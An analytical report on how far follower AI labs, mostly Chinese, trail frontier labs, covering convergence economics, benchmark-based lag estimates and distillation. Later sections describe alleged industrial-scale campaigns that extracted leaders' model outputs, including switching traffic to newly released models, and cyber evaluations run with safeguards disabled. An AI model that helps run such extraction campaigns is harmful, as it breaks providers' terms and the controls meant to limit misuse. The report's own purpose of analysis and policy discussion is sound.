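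Labs are more like factories than whole economies. They use much the same chips, make similar products and compete for customers in many countries, so Rodrik's result is probably the better guide to them. But a factory can gain for decades from methods the leaders perfected long ago, whereas a lab gains much less from last year's AI methods.

More recent data fit the theory better. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian estimated in 2021 that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones unconditionally at 0.7% a year, a rate that would close half the gap in about a century. Kremer, Willis and You also found unconditional convergence since the mid-1990s.

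Economists disagree about why this happened. Kremer, Willis and You emphasize better policies and institutions in poorer countries and slower growth at the frontier. Others, including Parello and Venturini, give more weight to the spread of technology. In the Nelson-Phelps model, better institutions raise *c* and a slower frontier lowers *g*. Either change raises the follower's level relative to the leader's, so the gap can narrow even if the advantage from backwardness itself hasn't grown.

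They also disagree about how much has changed. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the world distribution of income as largely stable since the 1950s, with a small increase in the variance between countries. Both descriptions can be right, because two or three decades of slow convergence would not undo much of the earlier divergence.

Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian found that middle-income countries grew faster than either rich or poor ones, so the gains have not gone mainly to those furthest behind. This is closer to the version of the model with a limit. Using data on 179 economies from 1950 to 2019, Parello and Venturini found that countries benefit from the leader's knowledge only if they have at least roughly a quarter as much capital per worker as the United States. They explain this by the fixed cost of adopting technology, which a country too far behind can't cover. For a country just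 behind the frontier, the last improvements aren't worth the expense, so it matches the leader's growth but stays somewhat poorer.

The two threshold studies differ on what a follower needs. Benhabib and Spiegel's threshold is in years of schooling, while Parello and Venturini say that their capital threshold holds regardless of schooling or research. In AI, a follower would be held back by a shortage of researchers under the first threshold and of chips under the second. Countries with more schooling also tend to have more machinery, so it is hard to tell from cross-country data which threshold matters.

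### A calibration for AI

Rates measured in decades are little help with gaps measured in months. In November 2026 an economist at Texas A&M University proposed figures for AI itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long an international pause in AI development could last before a cheating follower overtook the leader. Gan's follower, a country rather than a single lab, advances in two ways:

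follower's speed = own research + *δ* × (gap to the leader)

The second term, diffusion, works like copying in Nelson and Phelps. In the main version, *δ* is 10.6% a month, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

Gan arrives at that share by comparing two time lags. The follower is six months behind, meaning that the leader had the follower's present capability six months ago. But if the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to reach it, because there would be less and less left to copy. A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, makes the logic easier to see. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, then

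catch-up time ÷ current lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

Twelve months divided by six is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then makes up 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's speed. The follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and the second half in more than eight.

The 80% is only as reliable as the six and the twelve, which Gan did not measure. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan describes them as judgments used for illustration. The scenario also begins at a future date, when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. Gan says that the model implies the diffusion share and that nobody has measured it directly.

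Small changes in the assumptions change the share a lot. With a twelve-month catch-up time, Gan gets 94% for a current lag of four months and 58% for a lag of eight. With a six-month lag, the same formula gives about 45% if the catch-up time is eight months and zero if it is six.

The equation also leaves out absorptive capacity. It adds the two sources of progress together, which implies that a follower that closed its research department would keep 81% of its initial speed. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that the follower would soon lose much of the diffusion too, so "own" and "borrowed" progress are less separate than the percentage suggests.

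A better estimate might start from compute. Outsiders can estimate a follower's compute, at least roughly, but nobody can observe how long it would take to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which would take only 1.7% of the leader's compute. In another case with the same six-month lag, it runs at 42% of the leader's pace, which would take about 18% of the leader's compute, and the diffusion share falls to 41%.

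## How far behind the follower labs are

Gan's estimate of how much a follower owes to diffusion depends heavily on how far behind the follower is today. Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models between about six weeks and eight months behind the frontier. People disagree partly about the models themselves, but more about how to convert test scores into months of lag.

### From scores to months

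Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, because a model that gets 60% on a hard test may be better than one that gets 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the answers. A question is probably hard if only strong students get it right, and students are probably strong if they get many such questions right. In AI, the students are models and the questions are benchmark tasks.

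CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a simple version of this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. In that version, the chance that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

so only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success:

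ratio of odds = 3^(difference in points ÷ 200)

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the true multiple could easily be anywhere from 10 to 16.

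Most of CAISI's individual benchmarks show a smaller difference. On PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 4.5 times V4 Pro's. A benchmark average includes tasks that both models do easily and tasks that neither can do, which narrows the gap between their averages.

To measure the gap in time rather than points, CAISI looked for the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. This lag is backward-looking because it counts back to when a comparable American model was released.

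Backward-looking lags change in jumps because leaders release models at intervals. In Epoch AI's ECI table, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scores 149.9 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released 13 days later, scores 151.6. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. No leader passed 151.6 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. A difference of less than two points, well within the margin of error, changed the measured lag by three months.

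The measured gap also depends on when it is measured. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that Chinese labs look one day further behind each day they don't release a model, then seem to catch up all at once when they do. A lab that releases a model every four months and is five months behind at each release will appear to be five to nine months behind.

The forward-looking lag requires a forecast. It equals the backward-looking lag if the leader and the follower improve at the same steady rate, and is longer if the follower improves more slowly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, another blogger, scaling01 (2026), fitted trend lines to ECI scores in July 2026 and estimated a backward-looking lag of 6.1 months for Chinese models. On the same trend lines, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027. The forward-looking lag is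 therefore eleven months if counted from that model's release, but less than eight months if counted from the date of the forecast.

### The estimates side by side

The table below also includes estimates from three other sources. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open-weight models from any country with the best closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) makes the same comparison using a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached.

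| Date | Source | Follower | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | ECI | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | Best open models | ECI | 4 on average |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
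| July 2026 | thezvi | Kimi K3 | Judgment from many tests | At least 4, probably 6 |
| November 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Closed models' earlier scores | 3.1 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Closed models' earlier scores | 5.8 |

The press often reports a level gap in percent instead. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Caixin Global (2026) cited a Stanford University figure of 2.7% in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

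A fall in the percentage gap on one consistent scale, such as Bloomberg's, is informative, but the size of any single percentage gap depends on the scale. A leader that scores 98% on a test has 2.6 times the odds of success of a follower that scores 95%, though their scores differ by only three points. Ratings based on head-to-head votes have no natural zero. If the leader has 1,500 points and the follower 1,455, the gap is 3%, and adding 1,000 points to both would cut it to 1.8% without changing either model.

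Followers outside China vary just as much in how far behind they are. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April 2026, about two months after Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level. A year earlier, Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135, a score that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed nearly eight months before. Amazon's Ergo is almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's best model in Raschka's count. Meta and Amazon are both very rich, so money alone doesn't explain their positions.

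### After Claude Fable 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A new record immediately widens the level gap but doesn't change the backward-looking lag of any existing model, because the date when a leader first passed that model's score stays the same.

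The frontier's measured pace has also increased. In April 2026 the best score in Epoch AI's table was 159, for GPT-5.5 Pro, about 15 points higher than six and a half months earlier. That is a rate of 27 points a year, nearly double the earlier rate of 14. Epoch AI changed its scoring method during this period, but that moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average. A more serious problem is that the calculation ends on a record that was unusually high for the trend, so it may overstate the pace. If the faster pace is real, a follower three months behind now trails the leader by nearly seven points, compared with three and a half at the earlier rate.

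In the earlier example of the gap-closing model, doubling the frontier's speed cut the lag by a fifth. Open models were four months behind in May by Edwards and Emberson's measure, and the best of them was three months behind in December by Raschka's. This drop is weak evidence for the model, even though it is close to the predicted size, because the two estimates come from different people and Epoch AI had already put the lag at three months in October 2025. The predicted change, a fifth of four months, is also less than a month, which is probably smaller than the error in any of these figures.

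Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. Raschka's figures from a week later show no sign of this yet.

### How the choice of benchmarks changes the answer

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro rated the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. V4 Pro did much worse on benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported. It scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 32% to 71% on a set of cybersecurity challenges that CAISI developed. On three mathematics contests, it was at most three points behind.

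A lab that publishes its own results can pick the tests on which its model does well, and any lab can train, deliberately or not, on public test questions. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. But V4 Pro's low scores on the private tests don't prove that it had memorized the public ones. GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on the mathematics contests, which left almost no room for it to show a lead. The private tests were harder, and a real difference in ability would show up mainly on hard tests. Choosing the benchmarks in advance also doesn't establish that they were a fair set.

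### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4, on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then published a report, "China has caught up in frontier AI." According to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the accepted view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

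The Artificial Analysis index supports Fedasiuk. K3 scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and below Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, so it lagged by between 37 and 49 days on that index. However, scaling01 argues that the index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability, because 58% of its weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems.

Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was similarly selective, with 24 testing vision or agent tasks and none testing cybersecurity or long documents. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. Even Moonshot said in its announcement, which thezvi quotes, that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

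On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, which falls between the scores of models that OpenAI released in February and March. The table's range of 4.4 to 5.3 months reflects only which of those two models K3 is compared with. The score itself has a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Based on the leaders' scores in Epoch AI's table, the lag would be seven months at the low end of that interval and just under three months at the high end.

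thezvi's estimate of six months combines two different judgments. K3's post-training seemed closer to the frontier than its pre-training, which the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put at about eight months behind. thezvi attributes some of the good post-training to distillation. Moonshot had also run all its benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically means many more tokens than others use when they test Fable 5 or Sol.

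Fedasiuk has a good case on some kinds of work. Someone who wanted a web page or faster low-level code for AI chips could reasonably have chosen K3 over any American model that July. For general ability, the evidence favors a lag of several months (three at the low end) rather than a couple of weeks, because K3 did worst on the tests that Moonshot left out.

### A longer lag in cybersecurity

A week after the announcement, the British and American government institutes published K3's scores on cybersecurity tasks from a joint evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

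| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, tasks on which the model reached the most severe outcome | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network, full completions | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best models |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at cyber tasks, but clearly worse than the American leaders. The institutes gave their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability a wide margin of error because it came from ExploitBench alone, but zero against twenty is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Paying customers would have got less help from those models than the scores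 suggest, so the gap between publicly available products was smaller.

Barry's November estimate of the lag, which used a newer open model, is also longer than most estimates for general ability. The kind of task may explain the difference. The UK institute had earlier found open models four to seven months behind in cyber, down from six to ten months a year before, and thezvi notes that these models did worse on long tasks than on short ones. Another suggested explanation is that leading models refuse dangerous requests, which leaves followers with fewer good answers to train on.

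### Errors in both directions

Release dates probably make followers look closer than they are. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, had an ECI score that OpenAI's o3 had been the first model to pass. The lag is seven and a half months counting from o3's release in April 2025, but more than eleven months counting from its announcement in December 2024, although the version announced may not have been identical to the one released. Similarly, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and three and a half months before the general release of Fable 5, a model of about the same ability.

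Followers also finish their models before releasing them, so only the difference in waiting time matters. If the leader holds a model for three months and the follower for one, the published lag is two months too short. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at American labs adds about a month. Mythos Preview did not change K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 scored far below it, but it raised the level that a follower still had to reach.

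Testers can also make followers look worse than they are. A model performs best with the right settings, enough tokens and software that suits it. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. But for agent tasks it used a standard agent program and fixed token budgets. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one well-known coding benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably for such reasons. A standard setup lowers every model's scores, but it could lower an unfamiliar open model's scores more. Trend lines have a similar effect because they smooth out sudden improvements. If K3 broke the Chinese trend, scaling01's trend-based estimate of a 6.1-month lag is too high.

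The delays before release are large and partly documented, but nobody has measured how much Chinese models lose in outside tests. The published lags are therefore more likely to understate than overstate the gap between when each lab could first build a given model. Customers can't use unreleased models, so for them release dates are the right comparison.

### Whether laggards improve faster

A constant lag can't show whether distance itself helps a follower. The most direct test comes from Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. They used Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For 12 developers, they identified 106 occasions on which a new model replaced the old one as the developer's highest rated. They then asked whether the new model improved more in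 categories where the old one had been further behind the best rival:

improvement = developer's usual gain in the category + typical gain in that category and quarter + *β* × gap to best rival

Raman and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.48 (standard error 0.12), so a gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The slope was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and it stayed positive when they controlled for the old model's overall strength.

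The equation allows each developer its own usual gain in each category, so it compares a lab with itself at different times. It can show that Mistral improves more when it is unusually far behind, but not that Mistral improves more than Google because it is further behind, so it is not quite a test of the advantage of backwardness. When Raman and colleagues compared categories within a single release, the slope rose to 0.95, which suggests that labs are largely improving in their weak categories, something they can do without getting any closer to the leader overall.

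Mean reversion could also produce a positive slope. If bad luck in the voting gives a model too low a rating, its gap looks too large, and its successor then appears to improve more than it did. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and the estimate fell only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each. Any "improvement" between the halves had to be noise, and it produced a false slope of about 0.10.

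Neither check deals with a second kind of mean reversion, which would occur even with perfect ratings. If a lab's position relative to the leader drifted at random, with nothing pulling it forward, a gap above its average would still tend to be followed by smaller ones, because that average comes from the same few releases that the regression uses. With about nine releases per developer, as here, the standard formula for this bias gives a false slope of around 0.3, more than half of the 0.48.

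Diminishing returns are another possible explanation. Training data that raises a weak model's mathematics score by ten points might raise a strong model's by only two, so the weaker lab gains more from the same effort. In Raman and colleagues' theory, diminishing returns and the wish to win comparisons are enough to make laggards catch up without borrowing from the leader.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with borrowing. They split the gap into its two parts, the developer's own old rating and the best rival's rating. If labs improved by closing 48% of the gap, a rival 10 points stronger should lead to a new model about 4.8 points stronger. Instead the estimate was 0.8 points weaker, with a 95% interval from about 3 points weaker to 1.5 points stronger. Labs improved where they had been weak, whether or not a rival was especially strong. However, the test removes the general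 rise in ratings each quarter, which would contain much of the effect if followers borrow from the frontier as a whole.

Raman and colleagues also found that the field has become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between Arena's top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Part of this is probably because Arena ranks more models now, which makes fiftieth place harder to reach. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4 times. Arena's voters mostly judge ordinary requests, and once many models handle those well, the votes distinguish them less clearly. A better test of borrowing would compare a follower that gains or loses access to a leader's work with similar followers whose access doesn't change.

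## Training on a leader's outputs

The most direct way to borrow from a leading lab is to ask its model questions and train on the answers, which is called distillation. A lab that buys a leader's outputs can transfer some of the leader's ability to its own model, whereas a German firm that bought a British machine in 1850 got the use of the machine but not its designers' skill.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused most of the best-known Chinese labs of training on leaders' outputs on a large scale. Even if every accusation is true, it is hard to tell how much the labs gained.

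### From probabilities to written answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in 2015, as a way of compressing a large model into a small one. Suppose that the large model, or teacher, is predicting the word after "The doctor prescribed a" and gives "drug" 60%, "pill" 30% and "walk" 10%. The small model, or student, learns to reproduce all three numbers by minimizing

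loss = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Hinton and colleagues also flattened the teacher's probabilities during training, so that unlikely words had more influence. One such setting turns 60, 30 and 10 into about 47, 33 and 19.

A student that sees only the teacher's text learns much less from each word, because the text shows only that the teacher wrote "drug" this time. To estimate the teacher's 30% probability for "pill" to within nine percentage points, the student would need about a hundred continuations of the same sentence.

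Rivals can usually train only on the text a leader's model produces. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs don't expose the information Hinton's method requires. A lab can use that method on its own models or on open models whose licenses allow it. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, calls this authorized distillation.

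Distillation now mostly means supervised fine-tuning on answers that another model, the teacher, wrote, preferably with the reasoning included. A follower can also use the teacher to clean up data the follower already owns, or to grade answers from the follower's model. Lambert thinks most of this use is fairly mundane, with a lab using many tokens to refine existing data into a small amount of good training text.

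### What the teacher leaves undone

Distillation works best on a student model that has already learned a great deal. DeepSeek's distilled models started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had pre-trained. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1 this way, while DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 3,700 times as many. If a leader charged $25 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000, or about a sixtieth of the reported cost of V3. The follower still has to pay for pre-training, unless it starts from another lab's open weights.

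The follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning. Another model's answers can't replace the student model's own attempts, and generating those attempts uses most of the computing power. The follower also needs environments, which are tasks with an automatic way to check the result, such as a broken program with tests that pass once the model has repaired it.

However, a teacher can make reinforcement learning much easier to start. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts at it fail, because every attempt gets the same reward. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If training on the teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 81%. Without a teacher, the lab would need 168 attempts to reach the same chance.

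According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), this advantage grows during reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on a leader's outputs can solve more of the problems it meets, so it learns from harder ones and develops better strategies. The follower starts reinforcement learning with some abilities that the leader had to develop from scratch.

By the same arithmetic, a teacher helps a distant follower more than a close one. A model that already solves a problem half the time almost never fails 16 times in a row, so it gains very little from the teacher's solutions.

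### How much distillation saves

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of four sizes, and Epoch AI's comparison of these models with R1 provides the clearest public measurements. MATH is another mathematics test, and GPQA is the set of science questions on which R1 trailed o1.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
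| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within eight points of R1 on the AIME, although R1 has 21 times as many total parameters. Guo and colleagues also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored only 47%. For a model that small, training on R1's outputs took less compute than reinforcement learning and produced better results.

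The losses grow quickly as the student shrinks. AIME scores fall by three points from 32 to 14 billion parameters, and by 27 points from 7 to 1.5 billion. The smallest model scores 34% on GPQA, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing among the four possible answers. It still scores 84% on MATH, which suggests that small students retain ordinary mathematics better than scientific knowledge.

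Earlier attempts at imitation had been discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had copied ChatGPT's style but gained little or no ability on tasks that the training data didn't cover.

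Distillation has changed since then. Gudibande and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens, about a twenty-seventh of Epoch AI's figure for R1. R1's outputs also contain long chains of reasoning, so a student model can learn how to work through a problem as well as what a good answer looks like. Student models are now stronger before this training starts. The old finding still holds in part, because distilled models tend to recall facts poorly and may do well mainly on the tests their developers had in mind.

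Epoch AI converts such results into a saving by estimating how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same score. For the distilled Qwen models, the estimate is several times more on GPQA and hundreds of times more, or higher, on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts the MATH figure because the two estimates are so far apart, and looks for evidence from a wider range of tasks.

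Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means roughly a sixth of the training compute. But distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on how much distillation reduced the compute needed.

OpenAI's "mini" models are another example. They probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. On some benchmarks, though, the minis are much worse. They are also less relevant to followers because OpenAI had to train GPT-5 before it could distill it, so the mini made OpenAI's service cheaper to run without making the frontier cheaper to reach. A follower that distills a leader's model pays to use that model but not to train it.

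Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. Leaders also benefit, because they distill their own models. If distillation makes the leader's compute go twice as far and the follower's five times as far, a tenfold compute gap effectively shrinks to fourfold (10 × 2 ÷ 5), which still leaves the follower well behind.

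### The accusations of 2026

Most of the published counts come from Anthropic. It published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) in February. Reuters saw a letter about Alibaba that Anthropic sent to US senators in June. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave further figures in September. In these counts, an exchange is one request to Claude and its reply.

| Disclosed | Accused lab | Exchanges | Period | Average per day |
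|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | – |
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | – |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
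| September | Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added. The counts also cover different lengths of time, which makes some labs look more restrained than others. DeepSeek's September total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's.

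Other American companies have made similar complaints but given fewer figures. Google reported a campaign in February of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September. Two months earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models for Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

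The US government's position hardened over the year. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that foreign copies did not match the full capability of American models but sold for less (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). In July, he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable for K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

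In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement.

The agencies' evidence for the word "core" is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows how much effort the labs put into distillation but not how much of their models' ability came from it. The agencies also assert that distillation made development much faster and cheaper, but give no figures. They call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. That data may have cost little, though, and the larger omission is what American labs spent developing the models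 that produced it.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, which is hard to reconcile with the dates because OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. They may have meant later versions of the two DeepSeek models. In discussing K3, the agencies also state that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Anthropic, however, describes an attempt to extract data from Fable only in its account of Z.ai. It found that the vast majority of the Moonshot requests it counted over one ten-day period went to Opus, an older line of models.

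Moonshot also had little time to use Fable. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that restrictions on Fable began on its third day. Given K3's size, its pre-training almost certainly began before Fable 5 came out, so Fable's outputs could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

The accused companies have said very little. TechInformed reported that none of the three labs Anthropic named in February had responded by the time it published, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. China's Ministry of Commerce did reply, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the charges lacked actual evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese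 models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases.

That interval only partly supports the ministry. It suggests that Chinese labs did most of the work on their models before the latest American ones came out, but they could have distilled older American models during that time. They could also switch quickly to distilling a newer model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

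Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers were also skeptical of the claim about K3, citing a lack of evidence. Anthropic has published more than the government, including how it attributed accounts to particular labs. But it holds the underlying records, competes with the labs it accuses, and has long supported the chip export controls that it says distillation undermines. It seems likely that large campaigns took place, since several companies describe them independently, but the exact totals come only from Anthropic.

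### Exchanges are not capability

An exchange can serve purposes besides producing training data. Anthropic attributed to Z.ai at least three million exchanges over ten days in June, most of them for cleaning reasoning that Z.ai had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests and saved at least part of the results. Those exchanges served customers whether or not they improved a model.

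Nobody outside the labs knows how long the exchanges were, either. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. Epoch AI's figure for MiniMax alone is about 100 billion, or fewer than 8,000 tokens per exchange. Either quantity is enough to matter, since the Olmo 3 team fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks ten times that would be reasonable.

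More data from a teacher doesn't always help. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so a lab needs skill and experiments to use what it collects. This ability is a form of absorptive capacity. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs took, though it doesn't say how large the gains were or how many exchanges they required. If that is right, the later exchanges probably added much less than the early ones.

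The measured lags support the same conclusion. The exchanges that Anthropic counted rose from about 16 million in February to about 190 million in September, while the lag of the best open models fell by perhaps a month between May and December. If capability rose in proportion to exchanges, we would expect a larger fall. This evidence is weak, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns and the leaders were also moving faster.

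### The case that distillation matters less

Lambert argued in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training, and that any effect on their lag behind American labs would be hard to measure. Lambert considered the 150,000 exchanges then attributed to DeepSeek a small experiment that would have a negligible effect on V4. The most important part of the argument is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, which a lab has to carry out on its own model's attempts, and that Chinese labs' published research shows they are very good at it.

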